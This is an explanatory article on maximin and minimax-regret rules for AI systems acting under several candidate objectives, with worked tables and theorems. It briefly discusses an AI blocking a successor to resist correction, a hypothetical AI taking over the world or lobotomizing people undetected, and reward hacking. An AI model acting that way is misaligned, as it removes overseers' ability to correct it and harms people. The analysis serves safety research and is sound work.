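# Choosing the set of objectives a worst-case AI must satisfy, and how that set makes it cautious

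## Acting on several candidate objectives at once

Maximin over objectives is a rule for choosing an AI system's actions when its designers are unsure which objective is right. Usually an engineer gives the system one function that scores outcomes, and the system tries to maximize that score. Under maximin, the engineer supplies several functions, any of which might be the right one. The system scores each course of action under every function and takes the action whose lowest score is highest. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which functions to include. If the right one is missing, the rule does not guard against actions that score badly only under that function, and if the list is very long, the system may end up doing nothing.

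### Objectives, policies and baselines

An *objective* is a function that scores outcomes or behaviour. Decision theorists call it a utility function, and researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores, call it a reward function. A *policy* is a rule for what the AI does in each situation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the standard formal definition, in which a policy assigns probabilities to the available actions in each state of the world, and its value is its average total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

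Let u(π) be the average score of policy π under objective u, taken over chance outcomes. If a policy has an even chance of scoring 0 or 20 under u, then u(π) is 10. A worst-case rule over objectives uses that average and ignores the spread, so "worst case" here means the least favourable objective, not the unluckiest outcome.

The *candidate set* contains the objectives that the AI treats as possibly correct, or as deserving respect, when it chooses. A designer with evidence about which candidate is right can assign each candidate a probability. The probabilities before the evidence are the *prior*, and those after it are the *posterior*.

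Gains and losses in score must also be measured against a *baseline* policy, such as doing nothing, keeping the status quo, or following an existing policy that people trust. Liu and colleagues use a reference policy as their baseline. They adopt an earlier definition of reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed score. Under this definition, reward hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for a stand-in reward earns less true reward than the reference policy does, so a policy can do well in absolute terms and still count as a failure.

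### Why hold more than one objective

One reason to act on several candidate objectives is that people may not know exactly which objective is right. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He thinks this works for board games but fails in the open world, where people have very little chance of writing down what they want completely and correctly. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that most people know roughly what they like but cannot turn it into exact numbers, while a full reward function needs a number for every state and action. They add that people also confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a route to other states.

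*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of this. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt. She doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava, so she never decides whether to penalise it. An objective that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour on all her test maps, so her tests give no grounds for preferring either, and both belong among the candidates.

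Partial knowledge of this kind is common. Regan and Boutilier list several sources of it: an expert's upper and lower bounds on a reward, a user's answers to questions, and observations of what a person does. Each source rules out some reward functions but usually leaves more than one candidate.

The other reason is that people disagree. Many language models learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a *reward model* (a network that predicts how good an answer is) to the comparisons, then train the language model to score highly on it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that standard pipelines pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, even though annotators may disagree because a question is ambiguous or their values differ, rather than because someone made a mistake.

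*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) models each person's objective as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is whatever the training data leave out, such as who is judging. It proves that, with unlimited data, standard fitting to pooled preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. Pooling therefore does not even average what people want. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot's customers come mostly from high-income families. They mark down information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to give less of it.

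Suppose including the grant information makes 80% of customers worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. The average rises by 3.2 points. But comparisons record which answer a person prefers, not by how much, so the fitted model reflects only that four in five customers would leave the information out.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep several reward functions instead. They want the share of reward functions that score one answer above another to match the share of annotators who prefer that answer. If 30% of annotators prefer the blunter of two replies, 30% of the reward functions should score it higher.

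An AI can have the same list of candidate objectives either because it doesn't know which one is correct or because people disagree. If it doesn't know, only one candidate is correct, the weights are probabilities, and good enough evidence could rule out all but one. If people disagree, every candidate is correct for somebody, and the weights are head counts or judgements about whose claims matter more. Learning more about people does not make them agree. Russell therefore lists how a machine should act for more than one person as a separate research problem.

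Real cases combine disagreement and ignorance. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell suggests that a machine could learn billions of predictive models, one per person, which would differ from one another and each be highly uncertain. Disagreement can also be a source of ignorance. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats uncertainty about norms as the rational response to seeing that people and theories conflict. Accepting this means treating conflicting moral views as hypotheses, a substantial philosophical step that not everyone will want to take.

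*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) objects that methods for handling disagreement assume annotators have settled preferences. Some annotators may have none on the question they are asked. The set would then include an objective, fitted to their answers, that represents neither a hypothesis about what is right nor anybody's wishes.

### Two rules for the same set

Suppose the set holds objectives u1 to un, with weights p1 to pn that add up to 1. Two rules dominate the literature.

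| Rule | Choose the policy π with the highest value of | The designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (averaging) | p1·u1(π) + p2·u2(π) + … + pn·un(π) | the set, the weights, and a common unit for gains and losses |
| Maximin | min { u1(π), u2(π), …, un(π) } | the set, and a way to compare score levels across objectives |

In this example, an AI has three available policies and four candidate objectives. Scores are relative to doing nothing, so Nothing scores 0 on every objective. The bottom row gives the objectives' posterior weights.

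| Policy | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 4 | −2 | −6 | 6.58 | −6 |
| Careful | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2.39 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Weight* | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | | |

Bold's weighted average is 0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.12 × (−2) + 0.03 × (−6) = 6.58, and Careful's is 2.39, so averaging picks Bold. Maximin compares the worst score of each option, which is −6 for Bold, −1 for Careful and 0 for Nothing, and picks Nothing.

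The arithmetic is the same whether the weights are probabilities or shares of a population. If they are probabilities, Bold has a 15% chance of making things worse than doing nothing, but if they are shares, Bold is certain to make things worse by the standards of 15% of the people.

Maximin doesn't use the weights, which may appeal to designers who distrust their own probabilities, but it requires comparable levels. Designers must be able to judge whether −1 under u4 is lower than 1 under u3. Summing requires comparable units, so a gain of one point must mean the same under u1 as under u4, though each objective can have its own zero point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* works out these requirements for groups of people, and they carry over if candidate objectives take the place of people.

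Both requirements affect the choice, as small changes to the table show. Adding 7 points to every score under u4 doesn't change the preferences u4 expresses, since Nothing still beats Careful by 1 and Bold by 6. The three averages each rise by 0.21, and Bold still has the highest. But the lowest scores are now −2 for Bold, 1 for Careful and 0 for Nothing, so maximin switches to Careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met this problem when they planned for the worst case over a sample of reward functions. They observe that the zero point of a reward function is usually arbitrary, and that rewards only mean something relative to a reference. One way to supply the reference is to fix every objective at 0 on a shared baseline, as the original table does.

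Multiplying u4 by 100 while keeping the zeros fixed, as if someone had recorded it in cents instead of dollars, lowers Bold's average to −11.24 and Careful's to −0.58, so averaging picks Nothing. Maximin still picks Nothing, but a change of unit can change its choice in other cases. When two policies both beat the baseline under every objective, determining which has the higher minimum requires a common scale.

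The formula above takes the minimum once, over the whole policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking it separately at every time step. This is more conservative because the least favourable objective can change from step to step, so the policy's worst-case score can be lower than its score under any single objective.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for the expected score over a distribution of objectives is equivalent to planning with the mean objective. An AI given a single objective that scores Bold at 6.58, Careful at 2.39 and Nothing at 0 would behave exactly like an AI that held all four candidates and averaged them. Russell adds that this equivalence holds only if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. If the AI could find out which objective is correct before acting, it would choose Bold under u1 or u2, Careful under u3 and Nothing under u4, for an average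 of 7.12. The gain of 0.54 over always choosing Bold is the value of finding out, which an AI given only the mean objective cannot calculate.

### Which objectives, and which rule

Regan and Boutilier separate the question of what belongs in the candidate set from the question of how to act on it. Their set contains every reward function that fits what the designer currently knows. They compare three rules for choosing a policy given that set: expected value, maximin, and minimax regret, which minimizes the largest amount by which the policy could fall short of the best policy for the true objective. They reject maximin because it leads to conservative policies, but they leave the set unchanged.

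Probabilities can be used either to choose the objectives or to decide how to act on them, and the two uses are often confused. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes earlier work that infers a posterior over reward functions from demonstrations and then often optimises either the average reward or the single most probable reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also infer a posterior, but they draw a finite sample of reward functions from it and plan for the worst of the sample. Their method uses the probabilities to choose which objectives to include, then treats those objectives alike. The same is true if a designer instead includes a credible region, which is a set of objectives that together hold a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%.

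Someone who thinks Nothing is a poor choice in the example could be objecting to the set of candidates or to the rule for acting on them. They may think u4 is a mistake and should never have been in the set. Evidence bears on that objection, and if only u1 remained, averaging and maximin would both choose Bold. Or they may accept that u4 could be right but deny that a 3% possibility should count as much as a 60% one. This objection is to the rule, so evidence about u4 can't answer it. If u4 represents the wishes of 3% of the population, removing it from the set means deciding that those people's objections don't count, and its low weight alone doesn't justify that.

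## Why a larger set pushes the worst-case choice toward doing nothing

Of the three policies, an AI that follows maximin picks Nothing when the set contains all four candidate objectives, but makes more active choices when it contains fewer. The table starts with u1 and u2 and adds the other objectives one at a time.

| Candidate set | Bold's lowest score | Careful's lowest score | Nothing's lowest score | Maximin picks |
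|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1, u2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Bold |
| u1, u2, u3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | Careful |
| u1, u2, u3, u4 | −6 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

A policy's *guaranteed gain* is its smallest improvement over the baseline under any candidate objective. Doing nothing is the baseline here and scores 0 under every objective, so a policy's guaranteed gain is its lowest score. The highest guaranteed gain of any policy falls from 4 to 1 to 0 as the set grows.

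### What each added objective can do

The best guaranteed gain can never rise when a designer adds an objective. Each policy's new lowest score is either its old one or its score under the added objective, whichever is smaller. No policy's lowest score goes up, so the highest of those scores can't go up either. In symbols, if every objective in set C is also in set D, then for every policy π

min over u in D of u(π) ≤ min over u in C of u(π),

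and the inequality still holds after taking the maximum over π on both sides. The fall stops at 0, because the AI can always follow the baseline.

Adding an objective can lower the guaranteed gain and still lead the AI to do more. Suppose a medical AI chooses between no antibiotic (the baseline), a short course and a full course. Under an objective that counts only the patient's comfort this week, the short course scores 3 and the full course scores 2, so the AI prescribes the short course. The designer then adds an objective that counts only whether the infection returns, under which the short course scores 1 and the full course scores 4. The short course's lowest score is now 1 and the full course's is 2, so the AI switches to the full course. The guaranteed gain has dropped from 3 to 2, but the patient gets more treatment.

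Adding a weighted average of u1 and u2 to the set doesn't change the maximin choice, because the average never scores a policy below the lower of its scores under u1 and u2. Even with a thousand such averages added, maximin would still pick Bold, with a guaranteed gain of 4. A long list of similar objectives can therefore allow more activity than a short list of opposed ones.

### When a shared improvement exists

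In the four-candidate example, u4 alone is enough to stop the AI, because both Bold and Careful score below 0 under it. A set can also stop the AI when every candidate favours some change.

Suppose a city's planning AI can leave a plot of land alone, turn it into a park or build a workshop on it. One candidate objective measures quiet and the other counts jobs.

| Case | Park: quiet | Park: jobs | Workshop: quiet | Workshop: jobs |
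|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild conflict | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sharp conflict | 3 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

In both cases each building plan makes things worse under one objective, so an AI that must pick a single plan leaves the land alone. The cases differ if the AI can use a *mixed policy*, which picks a plan by lottery. In the mild case, a one-third chance of the park and a two-thirds chance of the workshop gives an average gain of 1/3 under both objectives. In the sharp case, no lottery gains under both. Any policy that did would also gain under every weighted average of the two objectives. But with a weight of 3/8 on quiet and 5/8 on jobs, both plans score −1/8, so every lottery between them also scores −1/8.

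If mixed policies are allowed, the AI can guarantee a positive gain over the baseline if and only if no weighted average of the candidate objectives makes the baseline optimal. The weights must be zero or more and add up to 1.

The proof treats the choice as a game against an opponent who picks the objective. For a finite list of policies and n candidates, the best guaranteed gain G is

G = max over π of [ min over i of ui(π) ]

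G = max over π of [ min over weights w of (w1·u1(π) + … + wn·un(π)) ]

G = min over weights w of [ max over π of (w1·u1(π) + … + wn·un(π)) ].

The second line equals the first because an average is never below its lowest component, so the opponent gains nothing by averaging. The third line follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a game like this, where both sides may mix their options, the order of choosing doesn't affect the result. In the third line, the opponent announces the weights first, and the AI then picks the best policy for that averaged objective. The baseline scores 0, so the AI can always get at least 0, and it gets exactly 0 when the baseline is optimal for the announced average. G is therefore 0 if some weights make the baseline optimal, and positive otherwise.

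The weights that stop the AI don't have to match anyone's beliefs. In the four-candidate example, all the weight is on u4, which has a posterior weight of only 3%. The condition also doesn't depend on units. If someone records u4 in cents instead of dollars, the weights that make the baseline optimal may change, but such weights still exist.

The economist Truman Bewley assumed a similar inertia in his model of human choice, in which people leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability distribution they consider.

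The guarantee covers only average scores. In the mild case, the lottery still ends with one building, and that building is worse than the empty plot by one of the two standards. A city that would object to that result even after a fair draw should rule out lotteries. The condition above would then still be necessary for a positive gain, but no longer sufficient.

### A candidate and its opposite

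The simplest set with no shared improvement contains an objective v and its reverse, −v. Any policy that raises v by 1 lowers −v by 1. Giving each a weight of one half produces an objective that scores every policy 0, so the baseline is optimal for it. Adding objectives can't create a shared improvement, because a larger set never has a higher guaranteed gain. If the baseline is immediate shutdown and every other available policy changes the average value of v, the AI can only shut down.

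A designer might include both objectives to limit side effects without deciding which ones are bad. Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, proposes something similar. A satisficer is an agent that aims for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. In his design, one agent aims to make a goal u high and another quantity v low, but it doesn't yet know what u and v are, and it can act only by designing a satisficer. A second agent aims to make v high, gives u a very small weight, and can veto the design. The satisficer must therefore bring u near its maximum, which Armstrong assumes is easy, without moving v much in either direction. Since the designing agent doesn't know v, Armstrong expects the satisficer to have little effect on anything except u.

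In a comment on Armstrong's post, jessicata suggests a simpler arrangement that picks v at random and gives a veto to each of two agents, one that wants v plus a little u and one that wants −v plus a little u. If the satisficer would raise v by one, the second agent vetoes it. Without the small share of u, the two vetoes together apply the same test as maximin over v and −v.

This test still has a serious gap, because it doesn't rule out gambles whose average effect is zero. A coin toss that raises v by 1,000 on heads and lowers it by 1,000 on tails scores 0 under both v and −v, so it ties with shutdown. jessicata describes the same problem on a larger scale. An agent could draw a goal at random from a carefully balanced mixture and let an AI with that goal take over the world. The average value of almost every v would stay the same, but the chosen goal would very probably be far from human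 values. So a designer who wants opposed objectives to keep an AI inactive also needs a rule for breaking ties or limiting the spread of outcomes.

A worst-case AI can also miss serious harm if no objective in the set resembles what people care about. jessicata argues that if the candidate objectives contain no high-level mental concepts, an AI could lobotomize everyone without changing the score under any of them. Armstrong replies that his design would register a large effect, because removing human opposition would make it much easier for an agent with almost any goal to achieve it. His reply depends on measuring what such an agent could later achieve, which plain maximin over scores doesn't do unless the candidate objectives include that measure.

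### If one candidate is a mistake

Designers who worry about leaving out the right objective will tend to include doubtful ones, and some of those will be wrong. A wrong candidate can stop the AI altogether, as u4 would if it were an error, or it can take up most of the AI's effort. Suppose an AI has 11 hours to divide between two tasks. Each hour on the first task adds 10 points under objective a, and each hour on the second adds 1 point under objective b. Maximin spends 1 hour on the first task and 10 on the second, so that both objectives gain 10 points. If b is the mistake, those 10 hours are wasted. Setting both objectives to zero at the status quo doesn't prevent this, because b is still harder to raise.

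A *soft minimum* reduces the effect. It gives low scores extra weight without ignoring the others. One common form, for scores s1 to sn, is

−(1/β) · ln[ (e^(−β·s1) + … + e^(−β·sn)) / n ].

Armstrong suggests using something like a soft minimum across the possible v, to avoid certain edge cases. The soft minimum approaches the lowest score as β grows and the plain average as β shrinks towards zero. With β at 0.1, the AI in the example spends about 3.1 hours on the first task instead of 1. But a soft minimum no longer guarantees that the AI won't make things worse under any of the candidates. With the original four candidates and β at 0.1, Careful scores about 1.1, Bold about −0.2 and Nothing 0, so the AI picks Careful even though it makes things worse under u4.

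A mistaken candidate objective might also give the AI a reason to resist correction. Suppose the AI predicts that people will notice the error and build a successor without the mistaken objective. Blocking the successor would raise the score under the mistaken objective. But if the baseline includes people building the successor, blocking it lowers the score under the successor's own objective. If the set includes that objective, its score drops below 0 and maximin rejects the plan. Otherwise, nothing in the rule protects the successor. This is a reason to make the set larger, even though the AI will then do less.

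### How many unrelated candidates it takes

Wendel's theorem, a result in geometry, gives the chance that a shared improvement exists when the candidates have nothing in common. Suppose an AI can slightly raise or lower each of d features of the world from the baseline. A change is then a list x of d numbers. Each candidate has a list a of the values of one unit of each feature. The candidate's score for the change is a1·x1 + … + ad·xd, and the change is a shared improvement if every candidate's score is positive.

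*Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) uses the fact that such an x exists exactly when the point zero lies outside the vectors' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. This is the earlier condition in geometric form, because a weighted average equal to zero is an objective whose value no change affects, so the baseline is optimal for it.

For N random candidates, the chance that some change improves all of them is

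2^(1−N) × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1) ],

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from N−1. It equals the chance of getting at most d−1 heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin.

The formula comes from counting regions. For each candidate, the changes it scores at exactly 0 form a flat boundary through the baseline, with improvements on one side and losses on the other. In two dimensions, three such boundaries are lines through a point that cut the plane into six regions, each with its own pattern of gains and losses. Keeping or reversing each candidate gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The changes in each region are improvements for all three candidates under exactly one combination, so six of the eight combinations have a shared improvement. If all eight are equally likely, the chance of a shared improvement is 3/4. In d dimensions, N boundaries make 2 × [C(N−1, 0)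 + … + C(N−1, d−1)] regions, and dividing by the 2^N combinations gives the formula.

With ten features, the chance falls quickly once there are more than ten candidates.

| Number of candidates (d = 10) | Chance that some change improves all |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

*Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) states that, under Wendel's symmetry, 2d vectors are enough for an even chance that the convex hull contains zero, for any d. As d grows, the change from almost certain improvement to almost certain deadlock happens over a narrower range of the ratio of candidates to features. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) finds that this range lies within a distance of order 1/√d from 2. With 1,000 features, a shared improvement exists about 99% of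 the time for 1,900 candidates and about 1.5% of the time for 2,100. The same paper shows that the formula remains nearly exact for some random vectors whose entries take only a few values, such as +1 and −1.

The theorem needs assumptions that real sets of objectives rarely meet. As stated in *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026), reversing any of the vectors must leave their joint probability distribution unchanged, and any d of them (or all of them, if there are fewer than d) must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Candidates meet the first requirement if they are statistically independent and each is as likely as its reverse. They can also meet it without being independent, as long as knowing the others doesn't help predict whether a given candidate points one way or the opposite way.

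Real candidate objectives usually contain such clues, because they come from the same evidence. Alice's candidate objectives for her robot differ in how they score lava, but they all reward reaching the target and penalise grass, so a quick route over dirt is good under all of them. The reverses of these objectives are clearly less likely.

A small amount of agreement among the candidates can make a shared improvement much more likely. Take 40 candidates and 10 features again, and suppose that every candidate's weight on the first feature is 3 plus a random error, while its weight on each other feature is a random error alone. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the first feature then improves any one candidate's score with a probability of 99.87%, and all 40 scores with a probability of about 95%. The probability that some change improves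 all 40 is therefore at least that high, compared with 0.05% when the candidates have nothing in common. If the shared weight is 2 instead of 3, the probability that raising the first feature improves all 40 scores drops to about 40%.

The theorem also assumes that the AI can move in every direction, so that for any change it could also make the opposite one. This makes the theorem too optimistic, because many policies have no opposite. Suppose the AI can only mix Nothing with ten other policies, and each policy's score under each candidate is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on 0. The same counting applies, but the requirement that no policy has a negative share in the mixture adds ten boundaries, so N + 10 replaces N in the formula. The chance of a positive guaranteed gain is then only 50% with ten candidates and about 0.05% with 30.

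### Where each objective's zero lies

Maximin tends to pick Nothing because Nothing is given a score of 0 under every objective. Adding 7 points to u4 made maximin pick Careful, and subtracting 20 from every score under u1 makes it pick Bold. Bold, Careful and Nothing then score −10, −17 and −20 under u1. No score under the other objectives is lower than −6, so each policy's lowest score is its score under u1, and Bold's is the highest of the three.

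With u1 left out, maximin over u2, u3 and u4 picks Nothing. Adding the shifted u1 makes the AI bolder. The proof about larger sets still holds, and the highest worst-case score falls from 0 to −10. But the baseline no longer scores 0 under every objective, so a fall in the highest worst-case score does not push the AI towards the baseline.

Changing the baseline also changes the choice. Suppose Bold is an existing policy that people trust, and the designer measures every score relative to it. Careful then scores −7, −2, 3 and 5 under the four objectives, Nothing scores −10, −4, 2 and 6, and Bold scores 0 under all of them, so maximin picks Bold. If Careful is the baseline, the lowest scores are −5 for Bold, 0 for Careful and −3 for Nothing, so maximin picks Careful. With these four objectives, each of the three policies wins when it is the baseline. A larger set therefore favours inactivity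 only if inactivity is the baseline, and if the baseline is a harmful routine, maximin favours continuing it.

### One minimum or many

Taking the minimum at every step is stricter than taking it once over the whole policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took it at every step in one version of their planner. Suppose a plan has two steps, and the designer scores each step relative to what the baseline would earn at that step.

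| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective a | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Objective b | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lower of the two | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The plan gains 2 whichever objective is right, so maximin over whole policies ranks it above the baseline. Taking the minimum at each step instead gives −2, so the AI stays with the baseline.

In the game, the opponent can now use objective b for the first step and objective a for the second. Taking the minimum at each step is the same as taking a single minimum over a larger set, which contains every objective formed by choosing one candidate for each step, with repeats allowed. With 4 candidates and 10 steps, that set has 4^10, or 1,048,576, members. It includes the original four, so the best guaranteed gain can only stay the same or fall. Adding only weighted averages of the candidates would never lower it.

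The same difference appears when a language model answers many prompts. A designer with several reward models can take the lowest score any of them gives each answer, then average those scores over all prompts. Alternatively, the designer can average each reward model's scores over all prompts, then take the lowest average. The first method never gives a higher result than the second, and it gives a lower one unless one reward model gives the lowest score on every prompt.

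Taking the lowest score at each step or answer gives a single reward function, so an engineer can train on it with ordinary methods. It also covers the possibility that one objective is right in some situations and another in others, which the shorter list leaves out. But if the designer is confident that a single candidate is right throughout, the added combinations of candidates are objectives that nobody considers possible, and including them makes the AI turn down plans that every real candidate favours.

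## Maximin value, minimax regret and comparison with a baseline

Some researchers who find maximin too cautious keep its set of objectives but change what counts as a bad result. Maximin counts a result as bad if the policy's score under an objective is low. These researchers instead compare that score with the score of a policy the designer already trusts, or of the best policy available. A policy's *regret* under an objective is the gap between its score and the best policy's score under that objective. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret across the objectives is smallest.

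All three rules choose the policy π with the highest value of

min over i of [ ui(π) − bi ],

where bi is a benchmark score for objective ui. They differ only in the benchmark.

| Rule | Benchmark for objective ui |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 |
| Comparison with a baseline | the baseline policy's score under ui |
| Minimax regret | the highest score any available policy gets under ui |

In the example with Bold, Careful and Nothing, the first two rules agree if Nothing is the baseline, because Nothing scores 0 under every objective. Minimax regret gives a different answer. The best available scores are 10 under u1, 4 under u2, 1 under u3 and 0 under u4. A policy's regret under each objective is the best available score minus the policy's own score.

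| Policy | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Careful | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret picks Bold, and maximin picks Nothing. If the AI can choose by lottery, minimax regret gives Bold and Careful a 50% chance each, which lowers the largest regret to 3.5, reached under both u1 and u4. No lottery does better, because with a weight of 5/12 on u1 and 7/12 on u4, the average regret is 3.5 for Bold and Careful and about 4.2 for Nothing, so every lottery has a regret of at least 3.5 under u1 or u4. Maximin still picks Nothing with lotteries, because any chance of Bold or Careful lowers the average score under u4.

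As the set of objectives grows from u1 and u2 to all four, maximin moves from Bold to Careful to Nothing, while minimax regret picks Bold each time because Careful and Nothing have large regrets under u1. Without u1, the largest regrets are 6 for Bold, 2 for Careful and 4 for Nothing, so minimax regret picks Careful. A designer who uses minimax regret therefore has to worry about mistaken candidates under which an action brings large benefits, as well as those under which it does harm.

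### Losses that no policy could avoid

Suppose a city's planning AI has two candidate objectives, one that measures flood damage and one that counts jobs. A storm is coming, and the flood score will be about −50 whatever the AI does. Plan A scores −50 on floods and 30 on jobs, and Plan B scores −49 on floods and 0 on jobs. Maximin picks B, because the flood score is the lower of the two under both plans and B raises it by 1. Plan A's regret is 1 on floods and 0 on jobs, while Plan B's is 0 on floods and 30 on jobs, so minimax regret picks A. Regret leaves out the 49 points that the city loses to flooding under either plan.

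For the same reason, moving an objective's zero point doesn't affect regret, but changing its unit does. If someone records u4 in cents instead of dollars, Bold's regret under u4 becomes 600 and Careful's becomes 100, and minimax regret picks Nothing.

Doing nothing would have avoided the 6 points that Bold loses under u4. Minimax regret still selects Bold because, under u1, Careful gives up 7 points and Nothing gives up 10. It counts a benefit the AI fails to provide the same as a harm the AI causes. That may be reasonable if the four objectives are guesses about what one person wants, and that person would accept the risk. It is harder to defend if u4 stands for people who did not agree to the gamble and would be better off with the AI switched off. Comparison with a baseline protects them because it never selects a policy that does worse than the baseline under any of the objectives.

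The simplest example of the difference is a set containing an objective v and its reverse, −v. Maximin with shutdown as the baseline then prevents an AI from changing the average value of v. Under minimax regret, an AI that could raise v by up to 10 or lower it by up to 2 would raise it by 4. That is 6 short of the best result under v, which is to raise v by 10, and 6 short of the best result under −v, which is to lower v by 2. Designers who include opposed objectives to keep an AI inactive therefore can't rely on minimax regret.

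Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares the rules for a health planner who knows the objective but is unsure of the facts. The planner knows only a lower and an upper bound on how well each of two treatments works. Suppose treatment A cures between 40% and 50% of patients and treatment B between 30% and 90%. Maximin picks A because its lower bound is higher, no matter how high B's upper bound is. The cure rate under A could be up to 50 percentage points lower than under B (90 minus 40), while the cure rate under B could be at most 20 points lower than under A (50 minus 30), so minimax regret picks B. With two treatments, minimax regret picks the one whose bounds have the higher midpoint.

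If the planner can divide the patients, maximin still has them give everyone A. Under minimax regret, they give B to 50/(50 + 20), or about 71%, of the patients and A to the rest, which makes the largest possible regret about 14 points. Manski argues for dividing the patients because either treatment might turn out to be the worse one, and a split limits the damage in both cases.

### Regan and Boutilier's case against maximin

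Regan and Boutilier define regret for an AI that acts over many steps. They describe a policy f by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards in a reward function r and adding up the results gives the policy's value, written r·f. For a set of possible reward functions, their definitions are:

regret of f under r = max over policies g of (r·g − r·f)

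maximum regret of f = max over r in the set of [ regret of f under r ]

minimax regret = min over f of [ maximum regret of f ]

maximin value = max over f of [ min over r in the set of r·f ].

Regan and Boutilier note that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. They prefer it to maximin because it guarantees that if the chosen policy has a maximum regret of 6, no other policy can beat it by more than 6, whichever reward function in the set is right. They object that maximin prepares for the worst reward function regardless of whether another policy would have done better under it.

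One experiment compared maximin and minimax regret on 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and five actions and so 50 unknown rewards. The AI started with an upper and a lower bound on each reward and narrowed them by asking a simulated user questions. Each rule was tested with two ways of choosing questions, one of which ignored the current policy and so gave both rules the same information. The minimax-regret policies were much closer to the best policy for the true reward than the maximin policies were.

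The design of these problems favours minimax regret, though. When each reward has its own independent bounds, the worst case is that every reward is at its lower bound. Maximin therefore selects the plan that would be best in that case, and the upper bounds don't affect it, just as B's 90% doesn't affect the choice Manski's planner makes. The true rewards were also random, so planning for all of them to be low seldom helped. The experiment is good evidence that maximin wastes opportunities under this kind of uncertainty, but little evidence about how it performs on a short list of objectives that conflict because people disagree.

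Minimax regret takes more computation than maximin. In these experiments maximin required only a pair of linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Exact minimax regret was practical only for small problems, although an approximation had an average error well under 10%. Minimax regret is harder to compute partly because planners usually work backwards one step at a time, which would let the opponent choose a different reward function at each step. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives an exact stepwise method for problems whose uncertainties are independent of one another. Uncertainty about the objective lacks this independence, because whichever candidate is right sets the rewards at every step. But if there are few candidates and the problem is small, an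 engineer can find the best score for each objective separately and then solve a single linear program.

A theorem in *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) gives conditions under which minimax regret can tolerate wrong candidates. Suppose an AI has to complete a task, and one candidate reward function is right in the sense that every policy scoring 8 or more under it completes the task and every policy scoring 3 or less fails. The best policy scores 10. Suppose also that some policy has a regret below 5 under every candidate, right or wrong. The policy that minimax regret picks must then also have a regret below 5 under the right candidate, so it scores above 5 and is outside the range where failure is certain. It might still score below 8, where success is not guaranteed.

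In the worked example, the task is to visit each of two places with a probability of at least one half. A standard method that infers a single reward function from demonstrations picks one that rewards visiting only one of the places, and the best policy under that function reaches the other less than a quarter of the time. Minimax regret over a large enough set of reward functions completes the task. The theorem doesn't help if every successful policy has a large regret under a wrong reward function in the set.

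### When the worst case is an environment

The most detailed recent experiments on minimax regret vary the environment and keep the objective fixed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one task, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so a mouse that heads for the corner scores almost as well as one that looks for cheese.

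The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average score over a fixed mix of mazes. A maze is *distinguishing* if a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal can fall well short of the best score for the right one. If the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the error that training tolerates, at least one policy passes training but pursues the wrong goal after deployment. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a policy.

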